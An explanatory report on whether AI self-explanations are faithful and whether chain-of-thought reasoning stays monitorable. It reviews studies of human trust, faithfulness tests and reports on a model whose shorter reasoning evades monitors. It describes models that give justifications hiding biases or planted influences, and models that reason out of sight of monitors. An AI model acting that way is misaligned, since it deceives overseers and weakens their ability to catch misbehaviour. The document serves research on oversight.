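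Readers often judge a model's reasoning by whether they agree with its conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in a model's reasoning and found that people's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with its answer. Those who agreed were also less likely to notice the errors.

But language models' explanations have helped on some tasks. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a trial with LSAT questions.

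| Help | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and its probability | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations led people to follow more right answers and also correct more wrong ones, and persuasion alone can't do both. The formula for combined accuracy implies that the AI was right on about 60 percent of the questions, so people with these explanations did about 12 points better than the AI alone. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so readers can check each step of an argument against the text. Bansal and colleagues found no benefit on LSAT questions, but their explanations were at most two sentences long, perhaps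 too short to expose a mistake.

A trial with radiologists is harder to interpret. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 radiologists each assessed 20 cases. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot and correct the model's errors.

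The figures for wrong diagnoses don't support this very well. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses 30 percent of the time when they saw step-by-step reasoning, and between 25 and 31 percent of the time when they saw the plain output. Those who saw the reasoning followed more of the right diagnoses, but they also got better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step had raised its accuracy from 75 to 80 percent. The group's advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but it wasn't significant on the cases where every version of the advice was equally right or wrong. GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists.

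Lists of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, were clearly worse than step-by-step reasoning. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists followed it in 63 to 80 percent of cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities.

Giving people the evidence may be safer than giving them an argument. In a fact-checking study reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 64 percent of participants opened both evidence passages for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Explanations didn't increase overreliance in this study, and participants often used the passages to recognize explanations that were persuasive but misleading. The evidence helps only if people read it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites research in which access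 to sources may have helped people identify wrong answers, and other research in which citations raised trust even when they barely supported the answer.

### Do explanations make people accept AI?

Companies and hospitals may also want explanations to persuade staff to use a model at all. Nagendran and colleagues asked the doctors in their study to rate the usefulness of the explanations from 1 to 5. Doctors in training gave an average of 2.2, and senior doctors 2.0. These ratings were unrelated to how closely the doctors followed the explained advice. The doctors rated the importance of evidence from randomised trials at 3.3 and that of observational evidence at 3.0.

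People's preferences are a poor guide to which explanations work. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, 70 percent of people judging beer reviews found the AI's help useful when they saw expert-written explanations, compared with 57 percent when they saw only its confidence. The explanations did not make their judgments more accurate. Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists considered all the formats about equally helpful, including the lists that led many of them to follow a wrong diagnosis.

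Patients may care more about a model's accuracy than about how it works. Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, collected 2,675 responses to imaginary cases in which people chose a human doctor or an AI to diagnose them. The researchers randomly varied the details, and more people chose the AI when told it was proven to be more accurate. But agreeing in advance to use an accurate system is easier than accepting a frightening diagnosis from it without being given a reason.

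Getting refused borrowers to accept the decision is a questionable goal for an explanation. Suppose a bank refuses 200 people, 20 of them wrongly, and a tenth of both the wrongly and the rightly refused complain. The bank gets 2 justified complaints and 18 unjustified ones. A soothing letter might halve both numbers, and the bank might conclude that its explanations had built trust, even though more of the wrongly refused people had given up. A letter that lists the facts the bank used might produce 12 justified complaints and 9 unjustified ones. The total would hardly change, but the bank would learn about 12 of its 20 mistakes instead of 2. To judge a letter, the bank would have to check how many complaints came from wrongly refused applicants, not just count complaints or ask applicants whether they felt satisfied.

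### Bad explanations or useless understanding?

Buijsman thinks the failed trials provide little evidence about the value of understanding. In the trials he cites, lists of factors and counterfactuals didn't help people predict the model's outputs on new cases either. On most philosophical accounts, someone who grasps an explanation can make better predictions. He concludes that these methods didn't make the models less opaque, so the trials never tested what people would do if they understood a model.

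*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) supports the first part of his argument. During training, participants could edit texts and watch how the model's outputs and explanations changed. They later predicted its outputs on new texts only slightly better than chance, and explanations didn't help. This was true even of linear models, which add up a weight for each word and which researchers usually consider interpretable.

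*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) is harder for Buijsman to explain. People estimated apartment prices with the help of a model, and some of them could see how it worked. Those with a simple, transparent model were better at predicting its outputs, so by Buijsman's measure they understood it better. But when the model's estimate for an unusual apartment was far off, people who could see how the model worked stayed closer to that estimate and made worse predictions than people who couldn't. In one experiment with 750 participants, people without a model did better on such apartments than people with one.

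Buijsman could reply that predicting a formula's output is only a small part of understanding it. Someone who really understood the apartment model would also know for which apartments its formula is inaccurate. This is a fair reply, but it moves his position closer to Fok and Weld's, because that understanding requires knowledge of apartments as well as the model.

Researchers could test the two views against each other by adding a group to the experiment on opacity. As before, some loan officers would see only the model's recommendations, some would also see explanations, and some would get documents for checking the facts instead of explanations. The new group would see explanations and practise until they could predict the model's estimates for new applicants.

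All four groups should spend equal time practising on loan files, so that the new group doesn't gain an advantage just from having practised more. The researchers should assign officers to groups at random, because those who learn the model quickly may also be better at judging loans. They would plant some errors caused by a bad rule in the model, such as treating every overdraft after a late salary as a sign of trouble, and others caused by wrong data.

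If Buijsman is right, the officers who can predict the model should correct more of the errors caused by the bad rule, without overturning more correct recommendations. The officers with explanations alone may do no better than those without. If the officers who can predict the model correct no more errors than the others, bad explanations weren't the only problem with earlier trials. The officers with documents should correct the most errors caused by wrong data whichever view is right, so the comparison should focus on errors caused by the bad rule.

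## Do more capable models explain themselves better?

An officer would need hours of practice to learn to predict the bank's network. If the bank used a language model instead, the officer could ask it why it put the woman's risk at 15 percent. nuFormer and boosted trees output only a number, but a language model can write paragraphs about the overdrafts and answer questions about them. Researchers call these stated reasons a self-explanation.

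### Why a convincing self-explanation may be unfaithful

A language model writes an explanation as it writes any other text, one token at a time, based on the text so far. After refusing a loan application, it might cite the applicant's overdrafts whether or not they affected the refusal. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that self-explanations are unlikely to come from genuine introspection. It adds that asking for an explanation may change the decision the model is supposed to explain.

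*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job, an intelligent, compassionate 54-year-old and a 26-year-old who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. When the older candidate was a man and the younger a woman, the model preferred the older one 26 percent of the time. When the researchers swapped only the sexes, it preferred the older one 70 percent of the time. Most of its explanations cited age and personal qualities, and none cited gender.

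Each of those explanations would have seemed reasonable to someone who read only that one. Luo and colleagues call an explanation incomplete if it omits something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites something that didn't. A reader can't detect either fault from the explanation alone, so researchers change the case and see what the model does.

### Measuring faithfulness by prediction

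Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure a self-explanation's faithfulness by how much it helps an observer predict the model's answers in similar cases. Their test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question about one case and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a similar case from the same data.
3. An observer who has seen the first case and the model's answer predicts its answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it.
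4. The model answers the second case, and the researchers check both predictions.

Suppose a loan officer does this for 100 pairs of applications. She predicts 70 of the model's decisions correctly without the explanations and 79 with them. The explanations could have corrected at most 30 errors, and on balance they corrected 9. The normalised simulatability gain is the improvement divided by the largest improvement possible:

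gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

(0.79 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70) = 0.30

A gain of 1 means the explanations corrected every error, and a gain of 0 means they didn't help. If her accuracy had fallen to 64 percent, the gain would be −0.20, and she would have done better without them. A rise from 90 to 93 percent also gives a gain of 0.30, although it removes only three errors per hundred answers.

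A faithful explanation can still have a low gain. If the officer can already guess what the model will do, even a perfectly accurate explanation adds little. *Self-CTRL* (2026) found this when it trained a model to follow its own stated rules more closely. Observers who hadn't seen the rules became better at predicting the model, improving from 73.0 to 78.5 percent accuracy, which lowered the gain.

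### What 18 models' explanations revealed

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases. Six of the seven datasets were tables of facts about people, which the researchers turned into short descriptions. The models had to predict, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or whether an employee would soon leave. Paired cases in these datasets differed in at most two facts. The seventh dataset contained dilemmas for a self-driving car. Five language models were the observers.

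Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11.0 to 36.5 percent. Mayne and colleagues also counted an explanation as "highly misleading" when all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading it.

| Family | Gain, from smallest model to largest | Highly misleading, smallest and largest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (0.6 to 32 billion parameters) | 11%, 16%, 24%, 29%, 34%, 36% | 15.1%, 7.4% |
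| Gemma 3 (1 to 27 billion) | 18%, 37%, 34%, 35% | 12.9%, 6.2% |
| GPT-5 (nano, mini, 5.2) | 33%, 34%, 35% | 8.4%, 7.7% |
| Claude 4.5 (Haiku, Sonnet, Opus) | 27%, 34%, 28% | 8.8%, 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 (Flash, Pro) | 31%, 28% | 5.8%, 7.8% |

The last column may overstate the harm, because it includes cases that the observers would have got wrong anyway.

One of the misleading explanations came from a dilemma about a car with failed brakes. The car could go straight into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, and explained that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into pedestrians. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices and gave a similar explanation.

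In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married female executive earned more than $50,000 a year, mainly because of her job. Its explanation discussed the pay gap between men and women but did not mention race or marital status. When the researchers changed her to Black and divorced, it predicted that she earned less. Because they changed both facts at once, the result doesn't show which one mattered.

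The wider results on income don't support what such cases suggest, that models hide their social biases. Misleading explanations were no more common when the two people differed in race, sex or age. They were more common when the people differed in education or occupation, which Mayne and colleagues take as a sign that models have trouble describing how they use the most relevant facts.

The models answered each question only once, so a single switch could be due to chance. To see how much chance mattered, the researchers ran two models repeatedly. An observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 78 percent for Qwen 3 32B and 91 percent for Gemma 3 27B. With the explanations, the gain was about 35 percent for each, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

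The gains also varied by subject, from 42.8 percent on diabetes to 6.0 percent on the car dilemmas. On those dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B's explanations made the observers clearly worse at predicting the model.

### Could another model have written the explanation?

An explanation might help an observer simply because it gives sensible reasons for the answer. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The original explanations produced a larger gain in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

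In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on her having been there less than three years, while Sonnet's focused on her low pay for someone of her age and education. The researchers then changed the case so that she had been at the company longer and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 changed its prediction and Sonnet did not. All five observers correctly predicted each model's response to the change when they used that model's explanation, but not when they used the other model's.

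Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they reach their answers, but if so, it adds little in this test. The GPT-5 models' own explanations gave a gain of 35.9 percent, and other models' explanations gave 31.7 percent, nearly nine-tenths as much. In the other model families, that share was even higher.

A different test found no privileged knowledge. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models on the same examples to predict how changes to a prompt would affect the behaviour of one of them. That model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did.

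### Why another study finds steady gains with size

In Mayne's results, the Qwen models improved with each increase in size. The Gemma models improved only up to 4 billion parameters, and that small model had the highest gain of all 18 models. The proprietary models showed no clear trend. Mayne and colleagues suggest that size matters only up to a modest level of ability.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) found a much stronger relation in ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. In its flip-rate test, a model first labels a text, such as a film review, as positive or negative. It then has to make the smallest edit that would change its label, and finally labels the edited text. The flip rate is the percentage of edits that change the label.

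The correlation between model size and flip rate was 0.87, and the flip rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Larger models also made more of their edits to words that human annotators had marked as evidence for the label.

The two tests measure different abilities. A model can do well on the flip-rate test without any special knowledge of its own decision. If it changes "dull" to "gripping" throughout a film review, almost any competent classifier will change its label. Larger models are better at writing such edits, which alone could raise their flip rates. Mayne's measure subtracts what an observer could have predicted without the explanation, but a flip rate has no such baseline. Researchers could add one by having a different model write the edits. If those edits flipped the label just as often, the flip rate would be weak evidence of self-knowledge.

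The choice of models probably matters at least as much as the measure. Kalyvas and colleagues tested no frontier models, and the trend they found can't continue for long. Going from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters takes about six doublings, which at 12 points each would add 74 points to a rate that can't exceed 100 percent. Mayne's Qwen models also improved steadily over much of their size range, and only Mayne's study covers proprietary models. The two studies mostly agree about small open models, except for Gemma, whose 27-billion-parameter model did no better than its 4-billion one. Researchers would have to run both tests on the same models to find out whether the measure explains the Gemma result.

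A third measure also favours larger models. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) inserted a word into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed and whether its explanation mentioned the word. In one example, a 72-billion-parameter model had to judge whether a description of a man sweeping the ground implied that he was outdoors. Adding the word "greyish" to describe a nearby building changed the model's answer from "can't tell" to "yes", but its explanation didn't mention the word.

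Siegel and colleagues measured whether explanations mention inserted words that change the answer more often than those that don't, because an explanation that repeats the whole question would mention every inserted word. If 20 of 100 inserted words change the answer, and the explanations mention 12 of those 20 and 16 of the other 80, the correlation between changing the answer and being mentioned is 0.36. Across 75 models with up to 72 billion parameters, larger models did better on every version of the measure. Like Kalyvas, Siegel and colleagues used only open models.

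Training can improve this score without making the model larger. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, rewarded models of about 8 billion parameters for mentioning an inserted word only when it had changed their answer. The correlation rose from near zero to as much as 0.664. The researchers also trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether a word had changed their decision. The models learned to do this but still left the influential words out of their explanations.

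### More computing power for each answer

A model can also become more capable by using more computing power for each answer. In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) had four frontier models solve 100 grade-school maths problems. Each model worked through a problem 1, 5 or 20 times, and Mehta took its most common answer as final. Mehta also asked for the answer without any working, and counted the working as faithful if the two answers differed.

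| Model | Counted as faithful, 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 51% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 89% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 44% | 48% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26% | 21% | 22% |

These figures are weak evidence on whether extra computing power makes explanations more faithful. A model that can do an easy sum either way counts as unfaithful, even if its working correctly describes how it got the answer. Claude's jump from 27 to 89 percent is also suspicious. The model generates each attempt in the same way, so taking more attempts should make the average more precise but shouldn't raise it this much. Something else probably changed between the runs, such as how the software extracted the answers.

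Mayne and colleagues also varied how much the models reasoned, and measured how well the explanations predicted the models' behaviour. More reasoning slightly increased the predictive gain from explanations for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and made no clear difference for GPT-5.2.

### Explanations of unexpected behaviour

Mayne's cases resemble loan applications, with a short list of facts and a yes-or-no answer. Karvonen and colleagues studied harder cases. They searched for unexpected behaviour in models' responses to ordinary users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed what a short piece of code did. The code's two inputs were misleadingly named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

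The researchers then asked two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, to explain behaviour of this kind. Observers had to predict whether a particular edit to the prompt would change what the model did. Neither model's explanations helped them, although Qwen3.5-397B is about 50 times larger. The researchers next trained each model on more than 20,000 explanations from their own investigations, many of which were probably incomplete or partly wrong. The trained models' explanations helped weak observers, but they were specific, confident and often wrong, so they misled strong observers.

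Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from Mayne's because of the type of task. Another possible reason is that the observers didn't use the explanations. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that language models acting as observers often seem to solve the task themselves, so an explanation changes few of their predictions. But the strong observers in Karvonen's study did worse when they saw the trained explanations, so they must have used at least those.

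The study also planted cues in some prompts, such as the user's opinion on whether someone in a story had behaved badly. When that opinion had changed the model's verdict, the small model acknowledged its influence 1 percent of the time and the large model never did. For cues in exam questions, such as a professor's supposed answer, the figures were 9 percent for the small model and 38 percent for the large one.

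Luo and colleagues studied questions where a planted hint had changed Gemma 4 12B's answer. On these questions, the model's explanations had a gain of −19 percent, so observers predicted the model better without reading them. When the researchers removed every fact the explanation hadn't cited and asked the question again, the gain rose to 12.5 percent, because an uncited hint could no longer affect the answer.

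Together, these studies show that very small models explain themselves badly and that moderately larger ones do better, but they don't show that the trend continues among frontier models. The proprietary models in Mayne's study date from January 2026 or earlier, and companies have released stronger ones since.

### What a reviewer can infer about one case

Suppose the bank's language model refuses the woman's loan and explains, "Three overdrafts in the past year outweigh her steady salary. Without them, I would have approved the loan." The loan officer can use this to predict how the model would treat similar applicants, but she should expect to be wrong fairly often. Mayne's observers wrongly predicted GPT-5.2's behavior in 27.5 percent of cases without its explanations and in 18 percent with them. These are averages, and she cannot tell from the text whether this explanation is one of the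 misleading ones.

The model's stated confidence is a weak clue. When Claude Opus 4.5 expressed high confidence in an answer, its explanation raised observers' accuracy by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 points at medium confidence. But across all 18 models, high-confidence answers were correct no more often than medium-confidence ones.

The officer also can't infer that the refusal was right, because an explanation can faithfully describe a bad decision. The models in Mayne's study predicted heart disease correctly only 48 to 61 percent of the time, yet their explanations still helped observers predict the models' answers.

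She can test this explanation, like any counterfactual one, by deleting the overdrafts and rerunning the model several times, since a language model's answers may vary. If it approves the loan every time, she knows that the overdrafts made the difference in this case. The evidence comes from the reruns, but she knew what to test because of the explanation.

If the explanation doesn't mention that the woman is divorced, the officer can't conclude that her divorce played no part. The officer can change that fact and rerun the model, or follow Luo's method and remove everything the explanation didn't cite. Even then, the remaining facts may reveal what the officer removed. For example, the account history would still include any regular payments from a former husband.

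A doctor can test an explanation in the same way. If a model flags possible cancer and its explanation cites the size of a lump, she can enter a smaller lump and see whether the diagnosis changes. The altered patient has to be realistic, however. Mayne and colleagues point out that changing one fact at a time can create impossible patients, such as a woman in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. A model's response to a patient like that may be a poor guide to how it treats real ones. The doctor also still needs a biopsy to find out whether the patient has cancer.

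## Can the reasoning of more capable models still be read?

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the bank used one, the loan officer could read its reasoning about the woman's loan instead of asking it to explain the refusal afterwards. A chain of thought is better evidence than a later explanation if the model needed it to reach the answer, but the newest models need it less than earlier ones did.

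### Why a model may have to write things down

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by around forty researchers including Tomek Korbak, argues that long chains of reasoning have to pass through the text a model writes. A transformer processes each token through a fixed stack of layers, from bottom to top. Each layer can use what lower layers computed for this token and earlier ones, but only the written token gets from the top of the stack back to the bottom, so the text serves as working memory.

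Suppose a model has 80 layers and each step of a calculation takes four of them. The model can do at most 20 steps in a row before it has to write something. If a problem needs 60 steps, each depending on the one before, the model must write down intermediate results at least twice. Anyone who reads those results sees part of the calculation itself.

The limit applies only to steps that depend on each other. A model could assess the woman's income, overdrafts and salary dates at the same time and combine the results without writing anything. It might still tend to write about the overdrafts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* describes this tendency as useful, because it can reveal misbehaviour that would otherwise go unnoticed, but not as robust.

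Training can also make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks acceptable, it may learn to write acceptable text regardless of how it reached its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) lists this pressure among the threats to readable reasoning, along with drift away from ordinary English. OpenAI tries to avoid the pressure by not grading the reasoning. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), explains that the company hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model from users mainly for the same purpose. A bank that buys access to a model with hidden reasoning may therefore never see the text its officer would need.

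### How OpenAI tested whether reasoning reveals behaviour

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict facts about a model's behaviour. The monitor is usually another language model, which reads the chain of thought, the model's actions and answers, or all of these. The researchers built 13 evaluations of three types.

| Type of test | What the researchers do | What the monitor has to work out |
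|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change something in the task, such as adding a hint | Whether the change influenced the answer |
| Process | Set a problem with only a few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs a certain theorem | Which steps the model took |
| Outcome property | Set a task where they can measure a feature of the result, such as cheating in a coding task | Whether the result has that feature |

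The score is the share of positive cases the monitor flags multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. Suppose a branch manager's irrelevant remark changed the bank's decision on 100 loan applications and made no difference to another 100. A monitor that flags 80 of the first group and clears 90 of the second scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags every application scores 1 × 0 = 0.

In almost every setting, monitors did much better when they could read a model's chain of thought than when they saw only its actions and answers. Models were also easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. OpenAI describes most of the leading models it tested as fairly monitorable, with exceptions. Monitorability was very low on one set of tasks about whether a model was telling users what they wanted to hear.

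Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results to make them more likely, had little effect on monitorability. In two of its largest training runs, OpenAI found that monitorability rose in the early steps and then stayed about the same. It warned that much larger runs might have a different effect.

Model size mattered more. OpenAI trained a family of models over a hundredfold range of computing power and compared them at the same level of ability. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could often replace a larger one that reasoned briefly, and the smaller model was easier to monitor. A larger network can do more computation between tokens, so less of its reasoning has to appear in the text.

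The replacement has a drawback, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. Suppose the large model uses ten times as much computing power per token as the small one, but the small one writes 20 times as many tokens to do equally well on loan applications. The bank would pay for twice as much computing, and applicants might wait longer. In OpenAI's comparisons, the smaller model was sometimes also slightly less capable. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend well, so the size of the tax is uncertain.

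Monitors also did better when researchers asked the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used a hint. Most of the benefit came from the new reasoning the model wrote before replying, and monitors that saw only the reply improved less. A loan officer who can see only the replies would therefore miss some of what the questions can reveal.

### GPT-6 Astra writes less of its reasoning

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. In tests that gave Astra no reason to hide anything, monitors that saw only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning.

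Most of the difference came from Astra's shorter chains of thought, which often left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needed. Some were empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared longer chains of the same length, much of the difference disappeared.

A model's reasoning does not always show what influenced its answer. In a test using health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. This would be a serious problem for a loan officer. If a branch manager's remark about an applicant tipped the model's decision, the officer might read two sensible paragraphs about overdrafts and find no trace of the remark.

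Astra's final answers to these health questions acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did. More generally, monitors given only actions and answers did better with Astra than with Sol. But monitors that were also given the reasoning generally did worse with Astra, so its more open answers did not make up for the loss.

OpenAI released Astra because other tests suggested that it was better behaved. In simulations of 54,218 internal coding tasks, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra 34 times, against 73 for Sol. But a model that is harder to monitor could get fewer flags without behaving better, so this comparison is weaker evidence than it appears. OpenAI also relied on other tests of Astra's behaviour.

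### The dispute over recurrent depth

A few days before Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that part of the model's network used recurrent depth, an unusual design, according to *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026). In such a network, also called a looped transformer, a block of layers processes its own output several times before the model writes anything.

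Looping raises the number of steps a model can take in a row. If the 80-layer network runs 20 of its layers five times, the signal passes through

60 + 20 × 5 = 160 layers

before the next token. At four layers a step, the limit rises from 20 steps to 40, although the network has no more parameters than before. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched standard ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power, so companies have a strong reason to use them.

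Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to measure how much sequential reasoning a model's design allows without written text. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, wants companies to publish this kind of information. Companies could do so without revealing everything about a design, and outsiders could then base their arguments on more than rumours.

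Several safety researchers told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent it set, because other companies might use much more looping. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited looping in Astra to keep its reasoning readable. Pachocki also expected monitoring to become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

Both sides had previously agreed on what companies should do. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) notes that Pachocki was an author of the 2025 position paper, which recommended that developers test monitorability, publish the results and consider them in decisions about training and release. Ryan Greenblatt, who warned about Astra's ability to solve maths problems "entirely in its head", works at Redwood, which also contributed to the paper.

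OpenAI says in the system card that it is quite confident design changes do not explain Astra's greater ability to follow instructions about what to write in its chain of thought. Design could still affect how much Astra can work out without writing. Later OpenAI research, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), found that some design changes do improve this ability.

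They also found that it improves as perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 is equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Developers try to lower perplexity in almost every new model, because better prediction makes models more capable. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the same relation and argues that looping can add to the effect.

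Avoiding recurrent depth, where a model loops through the same layers repeatedly, would remove one source of unwritten reasoning, but models would still do more of it as ordinary training improved. To find out how much looping contributes, researchers could train a looped and an unlooped model to the same perplexity and compare the hardest problems each can solve without writing out its reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues expect the chain of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent.

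### How hard a problem can a model solve without writing?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports, based on these tests, that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

One measure is the difficulty of the maths problems a model can solve without written working. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), reports that AISI found Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take the student up to about 6 minutes. Astra itself answers much faster than the student would.

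A separate estimate, Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, found similar results on a wider range of tasks. It fits a curve to a model's success on tasks that take people different amounts of time, then uses the curve to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Without written reasoning, this 50 percent time horizon was about three minutes for GPT-5.5, a model from earlier in 2026. The horizon for frontier models had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

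*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's time horizon without chain of thought is probably 15 to 40 minutes. At one doubling a year, going from 3 minutes to 24 would have taken three years. The earlier trend had suggested a time horizon of about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

The estimate is rough because many of the tests were too easy for Astra. It scored at least 98 percent on 10 of 37 benchmarks, which leaves little information about where it would begin to fail. On the short-answer tests, the fitted curve gave a horizon of 150 minutes. When the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all, the estimate fell to about 19 minutes. When they instead removed the benchmarks where Astra's performance hardly varied, the estimate was about 9 minutes.

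Averages also hide large differences between tasks. Without writing out its reasoning, Astra had a horizon of about 15 minutes on competition maths but less than a minute on one type of number puzzle. Succeeding half the time is a low standard for a loan decision, and with the imaginary benchmarks included, the horizon for 80 percent success was only about a minute and a half.

The figures could still understate what a model can do. The researchers added a string of counting numbers to some prompts, which gave Astra more tokens to process but no information about the problem. With 500 of these numbers, its accuracy on competition maths rose from 77 to about 89 percent. A model can evidently use irrelevant text to do work that the text does not show.

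These results show how much Astra could do without writing out its reasoning, so a short or empty chain of thought can rule out little. They do not show that Astra usually leaves out its reasons.

### Training a model to write informative reasoning

Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's answer. They use mutual information, which is the amount of uncertainty that reading one thing removes about another:

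information = uncertainty about the answer before reading − uncertainty after reading

If a reader of the woman's application thinks the model is equally likely to approve or refuse it, the reader has one bit of uncertainty. The chain of thought provides one bit of information if it leaves no doubt that the model will refuse, and none if the reader is just as unsure after reading it.

The researchers tried this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for example because training had compressed it. All three became easier to monitor. The method needs no monitor during training, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular one.

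But text can predict an answer without giving the reason for it. "This application looks weak, so I should refuse" would provide the full bit of information needed to predict the decision, but the officer still wouldn't know whether the overdrafts or the divorce counted against the woman. The experiments show that developers can repair some kinds of damage. It is harder to say whether the method would work on a model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing out its reasoning, because such a model relies less on the text it learns to produce.

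### Reading the network instead of the text

Researchers can also look for the reasoning inside the network, where the model does its calculations even when it writes nothing. One common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that adds to a finished model roughly what Steerling-8B has built in. The autoencoder rewrites the model's hidden state as a sum of features, each with its own strength, plus an error term. It is trained to keep the error small and the active features few. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature and try to name it.

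In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used this method to extract up to 34 million features from one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation in the hidden state.

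The error term can matter a great deal. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, also from 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced a layer's hidden state in GPT-4 with a reconstruction from 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. They also found that larger models needed larger autoencoders for the same accuracy, so by this measure larger models are harder to read.

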